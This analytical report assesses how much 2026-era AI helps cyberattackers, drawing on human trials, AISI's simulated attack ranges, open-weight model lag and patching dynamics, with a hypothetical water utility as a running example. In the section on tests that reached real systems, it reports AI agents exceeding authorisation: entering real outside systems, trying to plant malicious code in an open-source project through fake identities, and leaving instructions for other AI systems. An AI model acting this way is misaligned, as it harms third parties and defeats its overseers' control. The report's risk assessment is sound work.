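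Many teams had planned to work with the assistant step by step, but under time pressure they increasingly gave it whole tasks. This worked better for experts, whose requests contained more technical detail. Novices wrote poor prompts and often repeated a request, hoping for a better answer. However, a few people with little or no hacking knowledge used the assistant to learn what they needed, and then solved challenges they couldn't have solved otherwise.

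The researchers also ran AI agents on the same 17 new challenges, testing 12 combinations of agent software and model. The best combination scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points for about $96, which would have put it second among the human teams, but the other 11 varied widely. Even well-designed agent software did badly with weaker models, so delegating to an agent only helps much when the model is capable enough.

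Tang and colleagues also found that contestants with little hacking knowledge but a lot of AI experience got competitive scores, while those with moderate hacking knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. Skill with AI could partly replace skill at hacking. But the researchers measured AI experience by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI, so contestants with a lot of it weren't complete beginners.

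The results of a larger contest differ from RAND's finding that AI narrowed the gap between skill levels. Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams over three days. Among teams that attempted at least one challenge, 73% of those with AI completed successfully, compared with 46% of those without. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that the large gains went to experienced teams, while less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. The contest didn't assign AI at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. It remains unclear from the contest and the RAND trial which attackers gain most from AI.

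Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed one novice through almost a year of practice with an agent framework. The novice, one of the two researchers, had about six years of experience running and engineering computer systems but none in hacking. She used mostly Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7, both much older than the models in RAND's follow-up, and solved four of five challenges from an Austrian competition. She failed to solve the fifth after 20 attempts and ten hours.

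For comparison, Schachner and Wachter surveyed 29 people who had tried the competition's challenges. The novice spent four hours on the hardest problem, while those surveyed averaged nearly eight. But she spent seven hours on a beginner's problem that took them less than two. This is weak evidence about uplift, because very few people answered for some of the challenges and most of the 29 had some experience of using AI in their work. The novice's written reflections are more useful. She described not knowing where to start as a major barrier, and found that the AI helped by setting out possible approaches and breaking the work into steps. That fits RAND's idea of onboarding, though it is one person's account.

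Better agents may make poor prompting less of a handicap. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports a real case in which a low-skilled attacker breached 14 companies with such prompts. But Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) describes early users who found that even the strongest cyber models may need significant human expertise to work effectively. Those users tested the models in real-world environments, where someone has to direct the work and check the results. Attackers have much less to check in a capture-the-flag challenge, because finding the flag proves that the attack worked.

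### Why there is no newer trial

No published randomised trial appears to have measured how much AI from the second half of 2026 helps people carry out cyberattacks. Researchers have mostly tested newer models by letting them work alone. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), which includes OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, defines "help" as what an agent does by itself. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports success on a simulated network without human help.

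Trials with people are slow. RAND's took about five months to run and another four to reach publication. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run such studies in cybersecurity, biology and other fields. The experts described models changing during a trial, participants getting better at using AI, and AI being added to the control group's ordinary tools. Each of these changes makes it harder to say what the trial compared.

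The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants. With 55 people in each group, and the same assumptions as before, a study would reliably detect only differences of about 27 points or more. Three of the 16 were unlikely ever to be made public because of security or commercial concerns, so AI companies or governments may have newer results that outsiders can't see.

### Conditions the trials left out

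No published trial has given people AI and had them attack a working organisation without its cooperation, for legal and ethical reasons. Participants in a challenge know that the designer has made sure there is a way in. Someone attacking Ostley would not know whether a usable flaw existed, and could go to prison for looking. That uncertainty and risk would deter some people who would willingly spend eight hours on a practice system.

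The practice systems also had no one defending them. At a real utility, staff might notice the intruder, cut off access or change the passwords partway through the attack. Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests need active defenders, but that these tests are much more complex and expensive, and their results depend on how skilled the defenders are. Defenders can use AI too, and a trial that gives it only to attackers doesn't measure how much it would help defenders.

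The eight-hour limit probably makes attackers look weaker than they are. A determined person could spend weeks on Ostley, learn from failed attempts, buy stolen passwords or wait for a new vulnerability. An AI agent could keep working through much of that time at little cost. A trial lasting several weeks would capture more of this, but participants would be more likely to drop out and the AI would be more likely to change before the end.

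The participants also didn't have to operate physical machinery. RAND's challenges could show whether a novice can get into a computer, which covers the early steps of an attack on Ostley, but not whether the same novice, with or without an agent, could work out what a particular pump controller does and make it do something harmful.

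## What AI agents can attack without human help

In RAND's follow-up, the agent solved every challenge in under an hour. An attack on Ostley Water would take much longer, and an agent working alone would have to link dozens of steps and recover from its mistakes. AISI builds simulated networks to test whether agents can do this, and *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* gives early results on two of them.

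### Two simulated networks

The first range, "The Last Ones", is the 32-step attack on about 20 machines mentioned earlier. The machines are in four separate sections of a company network, so the agent has to use what it gains in one section to get into the next. The attack ends when the agent has taken over the whole network. The second range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of OT that runs a treatment works. Part of the attack goes through ordinary IT.

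The score for a run is the number of steps the agent completes. AISI usually does about ten runs with each model, then reports the average and how many runs reached the end. By February 2026 the best run had completed 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, or 69%. But the steps are not equally hard. A human expert would have needed about 6 hours for those 22 steps and about 14 for the whole attack, so more than half of the work remained. (AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours.) On Cooling Tower the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run completed more than three.

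AISI also limits how much computing each run can use. It measures this in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Scores rose with the logarithm of the token budget:

steps completed ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Here b is the number of steps gained by using ten times as many tokens. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million, so its b was about 6. The study found no budget at which the gains levelled off.

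A small team can substitute money for skill by buying more tokens, which takes no knowledge of hacking. A run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, according to AISI. But each further gain costs ten times as much as the last, so if the pattern continued, another six attack steps would take a run costing about $850.

Newer models also complete more steps with the same number of tokens. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o of August 2024 averaged 1.7 steps, and Opus 4.6 averaged about six times as many 18 months later.

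### The first complete attacks

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It finished in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. It got stuck on the IT parts of Cooling Tower and didn't finish, so that result showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

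By May a newer version of the same model had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points out that large jumps like this don't always require a new product. A test done when a company announces a model can therefore be out of date a month later, even though the model's name hasn't changed.

With only ten runs, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so luck could explain the whole improvement from three to six. Luck is much less likely to explain the change on Cooling Tower since February, when no agent got even halfway.

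AISI also uses a set of shorter tasks to estimate the longest task, measured in a human expert's time, that models can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed nearly all of the longest tasks in the set, which take an expert eight to twelve hours, so AISI could no longer measure their limit well.

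### Zero Energy

AISI's next range, Zero Energy, was much harder. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no route planted by the designers for the agent to find, and it follows many of the defensive practices that experts recommend to real companies. It imitates the IT network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research and, despite its name, has nothing to do with power stations.

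AISI published these results on 1 December 2026, and they are the most recent on any of its ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, broke in on all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra, the version before it, succeeded on all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run.

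The agents succeeded in all twelve attempts, so their true success rate on this network is likely above about 78%. How they got in is perhaps more important than the rate. They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, something AISI had not seen before in its ranges. An agent could succeed on The Last Ones by recognising a weakness that someone had put there, but that can't explain success on Zero Energy.

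A setup mistake helped the agents by giving them more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they began as intruders who already had a foothold. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other differences from a real company. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. The lack of users makes the network harder to attack in one way, since an agent can't trick an employee into opening an email. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

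*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests that Irregular, a security testing company, carried out with OpenAI. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra 226 goals on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra achieved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 39% of the "hard" challenges but none in the top category, and Irregular concluded that the model's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

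That seems to conflict with OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI says a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new attacks on "hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support the rating. The two findings are compatible if "hardened" covers a range of difficulty, from a company that follows good practice to products that specialists have spent years securing. A utility serving 60,000 people is probably easier to break into than either.

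AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, so there is no comparable score for Anthropic's Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) described Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, as a modest improvement on earlier cyber results. The latest published range score for industrial systems appears to be the 3 out of 10 on Cooling Tower from May. Cooling Tower is only one simulated system, so the score is a narrow basis for judging what agents could do to a treatment works.

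### What anyone can download

The public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has its safeguards on, so paying customers don't get the model that AISI tested. OpenAI reserves a more permissive version for security workers it has approved. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A persistent attacker might get some requests through, but a long attack needs many to succeed, and OpenAI can close the account at any point.

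Open-weight models have no such barrier. In July 2026 AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release for download. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The table compares Kimi K3's results on The Last Ones with those of other models, all with up to 100 million tokens per run.

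| Model | Date | Can anyone download it? | Average steps (of 32) | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | No | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | No | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Yes | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Yes | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading US models | July 2026 | No | 28.5 | Up to 7 of 10 |

A success rate of one in ten is still useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If each run costs $50, a complete attack costs $500 on average, and ten runs have about a 65% chance of producing at least one. On a real network, however, a failed attempt could alert the staff and make the next one harder. The true rate is also very uncertain, since one success in ten runs is compatible with anything from under 1% to about 45%.

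The table suggests that downloadable models trail restricted ones by roughly three to five months. Kimi K3 did slightly better than Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, and worse than the first Mythos Preview, released three months earlier. Counting from the first complete attack gives a similar delay, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and Moonshot planned to release K3's weights by 27 July, less than four months later. These delays are close to the short end of the four to seven months that AISI had estimated for GLM-5.2.

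For the hardest technical work, the delay is probably longer. UK AISI and CAISI also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and asked them to develop exploits. On average, the leading models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses on the target, for 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

If the delay of four to seven months held, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra's performance on Zero Energy between March and June 2027. This could happen somewhat earlier, since GPT-6 Astra had the same ability before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. But Zero Energy required original research on the network's weaknesses, and K3's failure to develop the most serious exploits suggests that open-weight models are further behind on such research. The 2027 forecast is therefore a very uncertain guess,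 based on a small number of models.

In November, the NCSC reported that attackers were already running software built for authorised security testing on "cheap, capable open models" or on closed models accessed through illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. An agent that can't solve Zero Energy can therefore still attack targets that haven't installed last year's patches.

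### Plans for attacking industrial systems

Cooling Tower is one industrial system, and few models have a published score on it. In October 2026, Frenos, a cybersecurity company, tested ten models on a larger number of industrial problems. It gave them information about possible targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to work out the steps to a specific objective. Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts at a complete plan, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026).

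Three of the ten models produced a successful plan about 90% of the time. The best open-weight model from outside the US succeeded 36.2% of the time, and the best American open-weight model 5.2%. Frenos used fairly simple software to guide the models, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks better software would have raised the scores.

This is evidence about one bottleneck, the knowledge of a plant's process that Assante and Lee stressed. A model that can turn documents about Ostley into a sensible sequence of actions would save an attacker much of the work of learning the process. To carry out the plan, the attacker would still have to obtain the documents and get into the network, and the equipment would have to behave as the documents say it does. In its test, Frenos gave the models the information at the start.

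Three models that Frenos considered among the most advanced succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts, less than the best open-weight model. They may have refused some requests or been worse at the task. Because Frenos didn't name the models, nobody outside the company can check which explanation is right or compare the scores with AISI's. Frenos also sells security to the sort of organisation these results would worry, which is a reason for another group to repeat the test, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

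A bad plan could still do damage, because even a clumsy intruder can knock industrial equipment offline. If an attacker only wants disruption, the 90% figure may matter less than whether the agent can reach the equipment.

### Tests that reached real systems

During security tests in the summer of 2026, AI agents that were supposed to attack practice networks got into real outside systems. The agents ran on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most used basic means, such as exposed passwords.

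Some of this happened by accident. Anthropic describes four incidents in which testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Irregular had a similar problem on 29 July. During a capture-the-flag exercise, OpenAI's models found and exploited a real website that they had wrongly identified as part of the test.

AISI, by contrast, had deliberately allowed internet access. Between 25 and 28 July it carried out 122 runs with seven models on two ranges. It later identified 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that the testers had not authorised. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* attributes 17 of these to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

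In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the developers to accept it, but a human developer refused. The agent also left instructions for other AI systems to find and follow, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*. AISI discovered this only after its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, but that the setup didn't work.

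Nobody had prepared these real systems for the agents, so the incidents counter one objection to simulated results, that agents might succeed only where a designer has made sure there is a way in. But the incidents don't give a success rate, because agents with internet access may have tried many other systems and failed without anyone reporting it. The systems they entered were also mostly easy to break into. An exposed password, for example, would let in a human beginner too. The incidents are therefore good evidence that agents can break into poorly protected systems, but they add little evidence about well-protected ones.

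AISI's test is also evidence that agents can cause harm nobody asked for. The agents were trying to complete a practice attack, and the open-source project was only a means to that end. If a criminal told a similar agent to break into one company, the agent could end up attacking suppliers that many other companies also depend on, which is called a supply-chain attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attempted these attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. Another AI model simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk, and AISI had again switched off the filters that would normally block such behaviour.

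### Adding defenders

The biggest difference between these ranges and a real network is still that the ranges have no human defenders. Even Zero Energy, which has automated security controls, has no staff to investigate alerts and lock intruders out. AISI's results therefore don't show whether an agent could stay hidden, keep its access or do lasting damage on a network that people are monitoring.

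A hypothetical calculation shows how much detection could matter. Suppose an agent can complete all 32 steps of an attack, but staff might notice and stop it at each step.

| Chance of being stopped at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 1% | 72% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 3% |

Even fairly inattentive defenders would stop most attacks of this length. The real figures would also depend on the attacker, because an agent that retries a failed step many times is easier to detect than a careful one.

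In a small set of challenges about avoiding detection, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, even though GPT-6 Astra did more than twice as well as GPT-5.6 Sol against real software. If agents on larger networks also get better at breaking in without getting better at hiding, detection may be one of the more durable defences.

Another weakness is that AISI's main results come from only three hand-built networks, which might happen to suit the agents. *RangeFactory* (2026) used AI agents to build 1,148 practice networks from 287 different attack chains. In its tests, agents were much better at first breaking in than at moving from one section of a network to the next. The study came out in August, before the Astra models' success on Zero Energy, so it may understate what the best agents can do now. Repeating it with the Astra models would show whether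 they are as reliable on unfamiliar networks as they were on Zero Energy.

AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and staff who respond to incidents. The next version of Zero Energy will also have separate tests for an attacker outside the network and one who already has a foothold. Until those results exist, the length of the runs is a rough guide to how much time defenders would have. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra attack takes 15 hours, so it would overlap with a working day at most companies. At Ostley, where nobody watches the office network at weekends, an agent that started on Friday evening would probably have finished by Saturday lunchtime.

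## Whether flaws are found faster than they are fixed

An agent that breaks into Ostley's office network over a weekend will often need a vulnerability that Ostley hasn't patched. Whether one exists on Friday evening depends on how quickly someone finds each flaw, an attacker writes an exploit for it, and Ostley installs the patch. In 2026 AI made finding flaws and writing exploits much faster. Installing patches still depends mostly on people, and many organisations are slow at it.

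### One flaw, many institutions

Suppose Ostley is one of 200 utilities that use the same remote-access software, and an attacker needs a month to develop an exploit for one product. That month's work would give the attacker a way into every utility that hasn't patched. If every utility used a different product, developing exploits for all of them would take almost 17 years. A small team gains more from shared software than a state does, since a state has the resources to work on many products at once.

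Sharing software also changes how losses are spread over time. Suppose each of 200 utilities has a 1% chance per year of an attacker getting in through its remote-access software. On average, two utilities will be hit each year, whether or not they share a product. If they all use different products, the chance of more than ten being hit in one year is less than one in 10,000. If they all use the same product, there could be a 1% chance that all 200 are hit together, and then no neighbouring utility would have engineers to spare.

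The NotPetya worm of June 2017 spread through a dependency of this kind. The attackers, whom the US and UK governments identify as Russian military intelligence, took over the update system of M.E.Doc, a tax program that most Ukrainian companies used. Inside each company's network, the worm spread by exploiting a flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier. It also took passwords from infected machines and used them to reach computers that had the patch. Andy Greenberg reports in *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) that the shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, and lost between $250 million and $300 million. Maersk could rebuild its network partly because a power cut in Ghana had taken one crucial server offline before the worm reached it.

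The largest recent example was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, according to Microsoft. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

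Neither event involved AI or a small team of attackers, but both are evidence about how far harm spreads and how long it lasts, the last two steps of an attack. NotPetya's victims lost their data permanently, while CrowdStrike's customers mostly kept theirs. An attacker who controlled CrowdStrike's update system could probably have erased the machines instead of crashing them.

Both events also reached companies through software updates, which companies install quickly because updates usually make them safer. Patching faster therefore carries a risk, since a company that installs every update immediately has no time to notice a bad one.

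### What AI found in 2026

AI was finding real software flaws well before 2026. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole told a US congressional subcommittee that an AI agent found and patched a flaw in the widely used database SQLite in 2024, during a contest run by the research agency DARPA. In 2025, researchers at Berkeley used that year's leading models to find 15 previously unknown flaws, and Google's Big Sleep agent found about 20. Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, which the large AI companies support, argues that the models of 2026 continued this trend and should not have surprised anyone.

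The reported numbers became much larger in April, when Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave selected partners access to the model through Project Glasswing, rather than putting it on general sale, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. The programme expanded in June, according to Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026). If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, as AISI estimated, the partners had a useful but short head start.

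Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published some of the clearest results. Its work with the earlier model Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. An early version of Mythos Preview then led to 271 in Firefox 150, according to Mozilla, quoted in Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Until a few months earlier, AI-written bug reports had mostly been a nuisance to open-source projects because they take seconds to produce and much longer to check, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Google's Chrome browser had a similar surge, with 1,072 security bugs fixed in two June releases, more than in the previous 23 versions combined, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google* (2026).

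These figures are encouraging for defenders because they count repairs that reached users. However, browsers are close to the best case, because their makers employ large security teams and most copies update themselves. Much of the software that institutions share comes from open-source projects, some of which depend on a few volunteers.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public record of flaws in open-source software. In early November the record listed 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Since September Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Anthropic says 94.2% of findings are genuine, but the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool built into many devices, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

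Part of that gap may come from disagreement about what counts as a vulnerability. Górny (2026), a developer of the Linux distribution Gentoo, points out in *The next circle of security hell* that many reported bugs are dangerous only under contrived conditions. A maintainer therefore needs to know a lot about how people use the software to judge a report. Few people have this expertise, and every report takes up their time, even if it turns out not to matter.

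The count by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, leaves out a lot. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared it with Anthropic's dashboard and found only part of the criticism justified. The public record doesn't include flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly repair in their own products, but outsiders can't check those repairs. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the reported flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details.

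VulnCheck also traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. That could mean the flaws weren't much use to attackers, or that developers fixed them in time. The first explanation fits less well with Google's data on AI-discovered flaws in general. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of those flaws let an attacker run code on a machine remotely.

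The large browser makers seem able to repair flaws about as fast as AI finds them. In open-source software, however, the public record suggests that AI finds flaws much faster than they are repaired.

### From patch to exploit

A patch protects the people who install it, but it can also reveal the flaw to attackers. A skilled person can often work out what the flaw was by comparing the program before and after the update, then develop an exploit for machines that haven't been updated. An n-day is a flaw that is already public and has a patch.

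Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, reports the first known case of attackers using AI to turn patches into exploits with no human involvement. Google's analysts found the system, named exploit_agent, on a server its operator had left exposed. It followed patches for popular web applications, drafted exploits and ran them. Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026) notes that two months earlier Google had seen no fully autonomous attack systems in use. The operator seems to have been most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

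This is strong evidence that attackers have automated the whole process, but weaker evidence that the automation works well. The server held data stolen from victims, but it also held ordinary hacking tools that could account for the thefts, and a comment in one file described the system as a pilot. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that defenders also face large numbers of AI-written exploits that don't work as claimed.

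A case involving PaperCut, which makes software for managing printers, is better evidence that one campaign can reach many organisations. Attackers were already using two flaws in the software as zero-days in late August. Once the flaws became public, security researchers used AI to develop working exploits within a day. Four days after the disclosure, a new campaign hit hundreds of organisations. Riley reports that the monitoring company GreyNoise believes the attackers built their exploits with AI, and that it found they had administrator control of one organisation's network within minutes. The campaign could reach so many organisations because they all relied on the same software, but nobody knows how long the same attackers would have needed without AI.

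Flaws found by defensive researchers can also be exploited before users patch them. Early in 2026 an AI agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which many organisations use. Within four days of the public disclosure one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw, and within a week five more were, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Disclosure helped only the customers who patched within days, but keeping the flaw secret would also have been risky, because another AI could have found it.

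Open-source projects have usually tried to gain time by preparing fixes in private and announcing them when ready. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that this protects users less and less, because AI agents can work out a flaw from public clues before the announcement. Madhavapeddy proposes that projects patch and release faster.

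Between January and August 2026, the number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 to 10,740, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Greig reports that attackers exploited 141 distinct flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by two thirds, from about 11 to about 18.

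The UK's NCSC gave a calmer picture in its annual report in November. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws. This conflicts with Google's count less than it seems to, because Google counts exploited flaws, and each one can affect a single victim or thousands. Google's count also grew more slowly than disclosures, and better detection could explain some of the growth. More than 67,000 flaws had entered the public catalogue in 2026 by late September, so attackers are known to have used only about 0.2% of them.

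### How much a faster exploit matters

Suppose a flaw in the remote-access software becomes public, with a patch, and that half of the utilities still unpatched install it in every period of *h* days. If attackers need *t* days to develop an exploit, the share of utilities still exposed when it is ready is

0.5^(t / h)

The table compares slow patching (*h* = 60) with fast patching (*h* = 10). The last two rows give the average time a utility spends unpatched while a working exploit exists.

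| | Slow patching | Fast patching |
|---|---|---|
| Still exposed, exploit takes 30 days | 71% | 13% |
| Still exposed, exploit takes 1 day | 99% | 93% |
| Average time at risk, exploit takes 30 days | 61 days | 2 days |
| Average time at risk, exploit takes 1 day | 86 days | 13 days |

A faster exploit makes the most difference to organisations that patch well. Of 200 fast-patching utilities, 25 would be exposed to the slow attacker and 187 to the fast one. To bring the 187 back down to 25, half of the remaining utilities would have to patch every eight hours, which few organisations could manage for long.

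Fast patching still helps against the one-day exploit, reducing the average time at risk by about 84%. An attacker needs time to reach each victim, so less time at risk should mean fewer break-ins, even if nearly everyone is exposed on the first day. Patching speed makes no difference against a zero-day until a patch exists.

The example also assumes that patching speed stays constant while the number of patches grows. In May the NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* told organisations to get ready for a rush of updates. Ollie Whitehouse, who wrote it, expected AI to expose years of postponed maintenance. Computer Weekly quotes him predicting a "forced correction" across all types of software. By November the NCSC had reported that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities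 in a month.

A modest increase in patches can overwhelm a small staff. If Ostley's two IT workers can test and install 40 patches a month and 30 arrive, they keep up. If 60 arrive, they fall behind by 20 a month and have 240 waiting after a year. They could start with the tiny fraction of flaws that attackers are known to be using. But that works only if someone else is attacked first and reports it, and with one-day exploits Ostley may be among the first victims. Skipping testing altogether would risk an accident like CrowdStrike's, but updating a few machines several hours before the rest would catch many bad updates.

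### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Better tools for finding flaws help both attackers and defenders, so the overall effect depends on who gains more. In Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's model of attacks on software, from *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), greater investment by both sides favors attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws. The attacker and the defender each have the same chance *p* of finding any one of them, and whatever the defender finds gets patched in time. The attacker succeeds by finding at least one flaw that the defender missed, which has a probability of

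1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

When neither side searches much, the attacker rarely finds a flaw. When both search a moderate amount, each finds flaws that the other missed, and the attacker needs only one. When both find nearly everything, the defender has patched almost every flaw the attacker could use.

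The answer depends heavily on how many flaws there are. With 1,000 flaws instead of ten, an attacker would almost certainly succeed even when both sides find 99% of them. The chance would drop back to 9% only if both found 99.99%. It is therefore especially important whether Mozilla's technology chief, Bobby Holley, is right that Firefox's defects are finite and that defenders can "finally find them all", as he said according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla had also seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

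The Firefox numbers are inconclusive. A stronger model found 271 flaws soon after a weaker one had led to 22 fixes, so the earlier search clearly missed many. If the next model searches the same code and finds very few flaws, that would be good evidence for Holley's view. Developers also keep adding code, which introduces new flaws.

The assumption that the defender patches whatever it finds is a bigger problem. It roughly fits Firefox, but it fits the open-source projects in Anthropic's record poorly, and a utility that takes months to install a patch even worse. For those organisations, more searching can help attackers even at the bottom of the table.

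In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton objects to asking whether a technology favours attack or defence, because the balance exists only between particular opponents and depends on their skills and organisation as well as their tools. Her main case is Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and that most experts attribute to the US and Israel. Slayton estimated that the operation very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost the defenders. But both sides probably valued the outcome at around a hundred times what they spent, so cost is unlikely to have been decisive.

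Cost matters a great deal to a small team, and AI has sharply lowered part of it. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on AISI's Zero Energy network cost a median of $168. Stuxnet's makers also needed centrifuges to test on and intelligence about one particular plant, and AISI's tests didn't estimate the cost of either. Breaking into an ordinary office network has become cheap, but Slayton's result probably still holds for precise physical damage.

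### Detection and deception

*The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, 2026) makes the most direct case that AI favours defence. Attackers rely on deception, because they have to get into systems and change them unnoticed, while defenders have to detect them. Maschmeyer argues that AI is very good at detection, particularly in large organisations with a lot of data to learn from, but poor at deception, because language models tend to reproduce familiar patterns. He expects AI to help attackers find flaws, but to help less and fail more often as they move on to developing exploits, controlling a system and producing the final effect.

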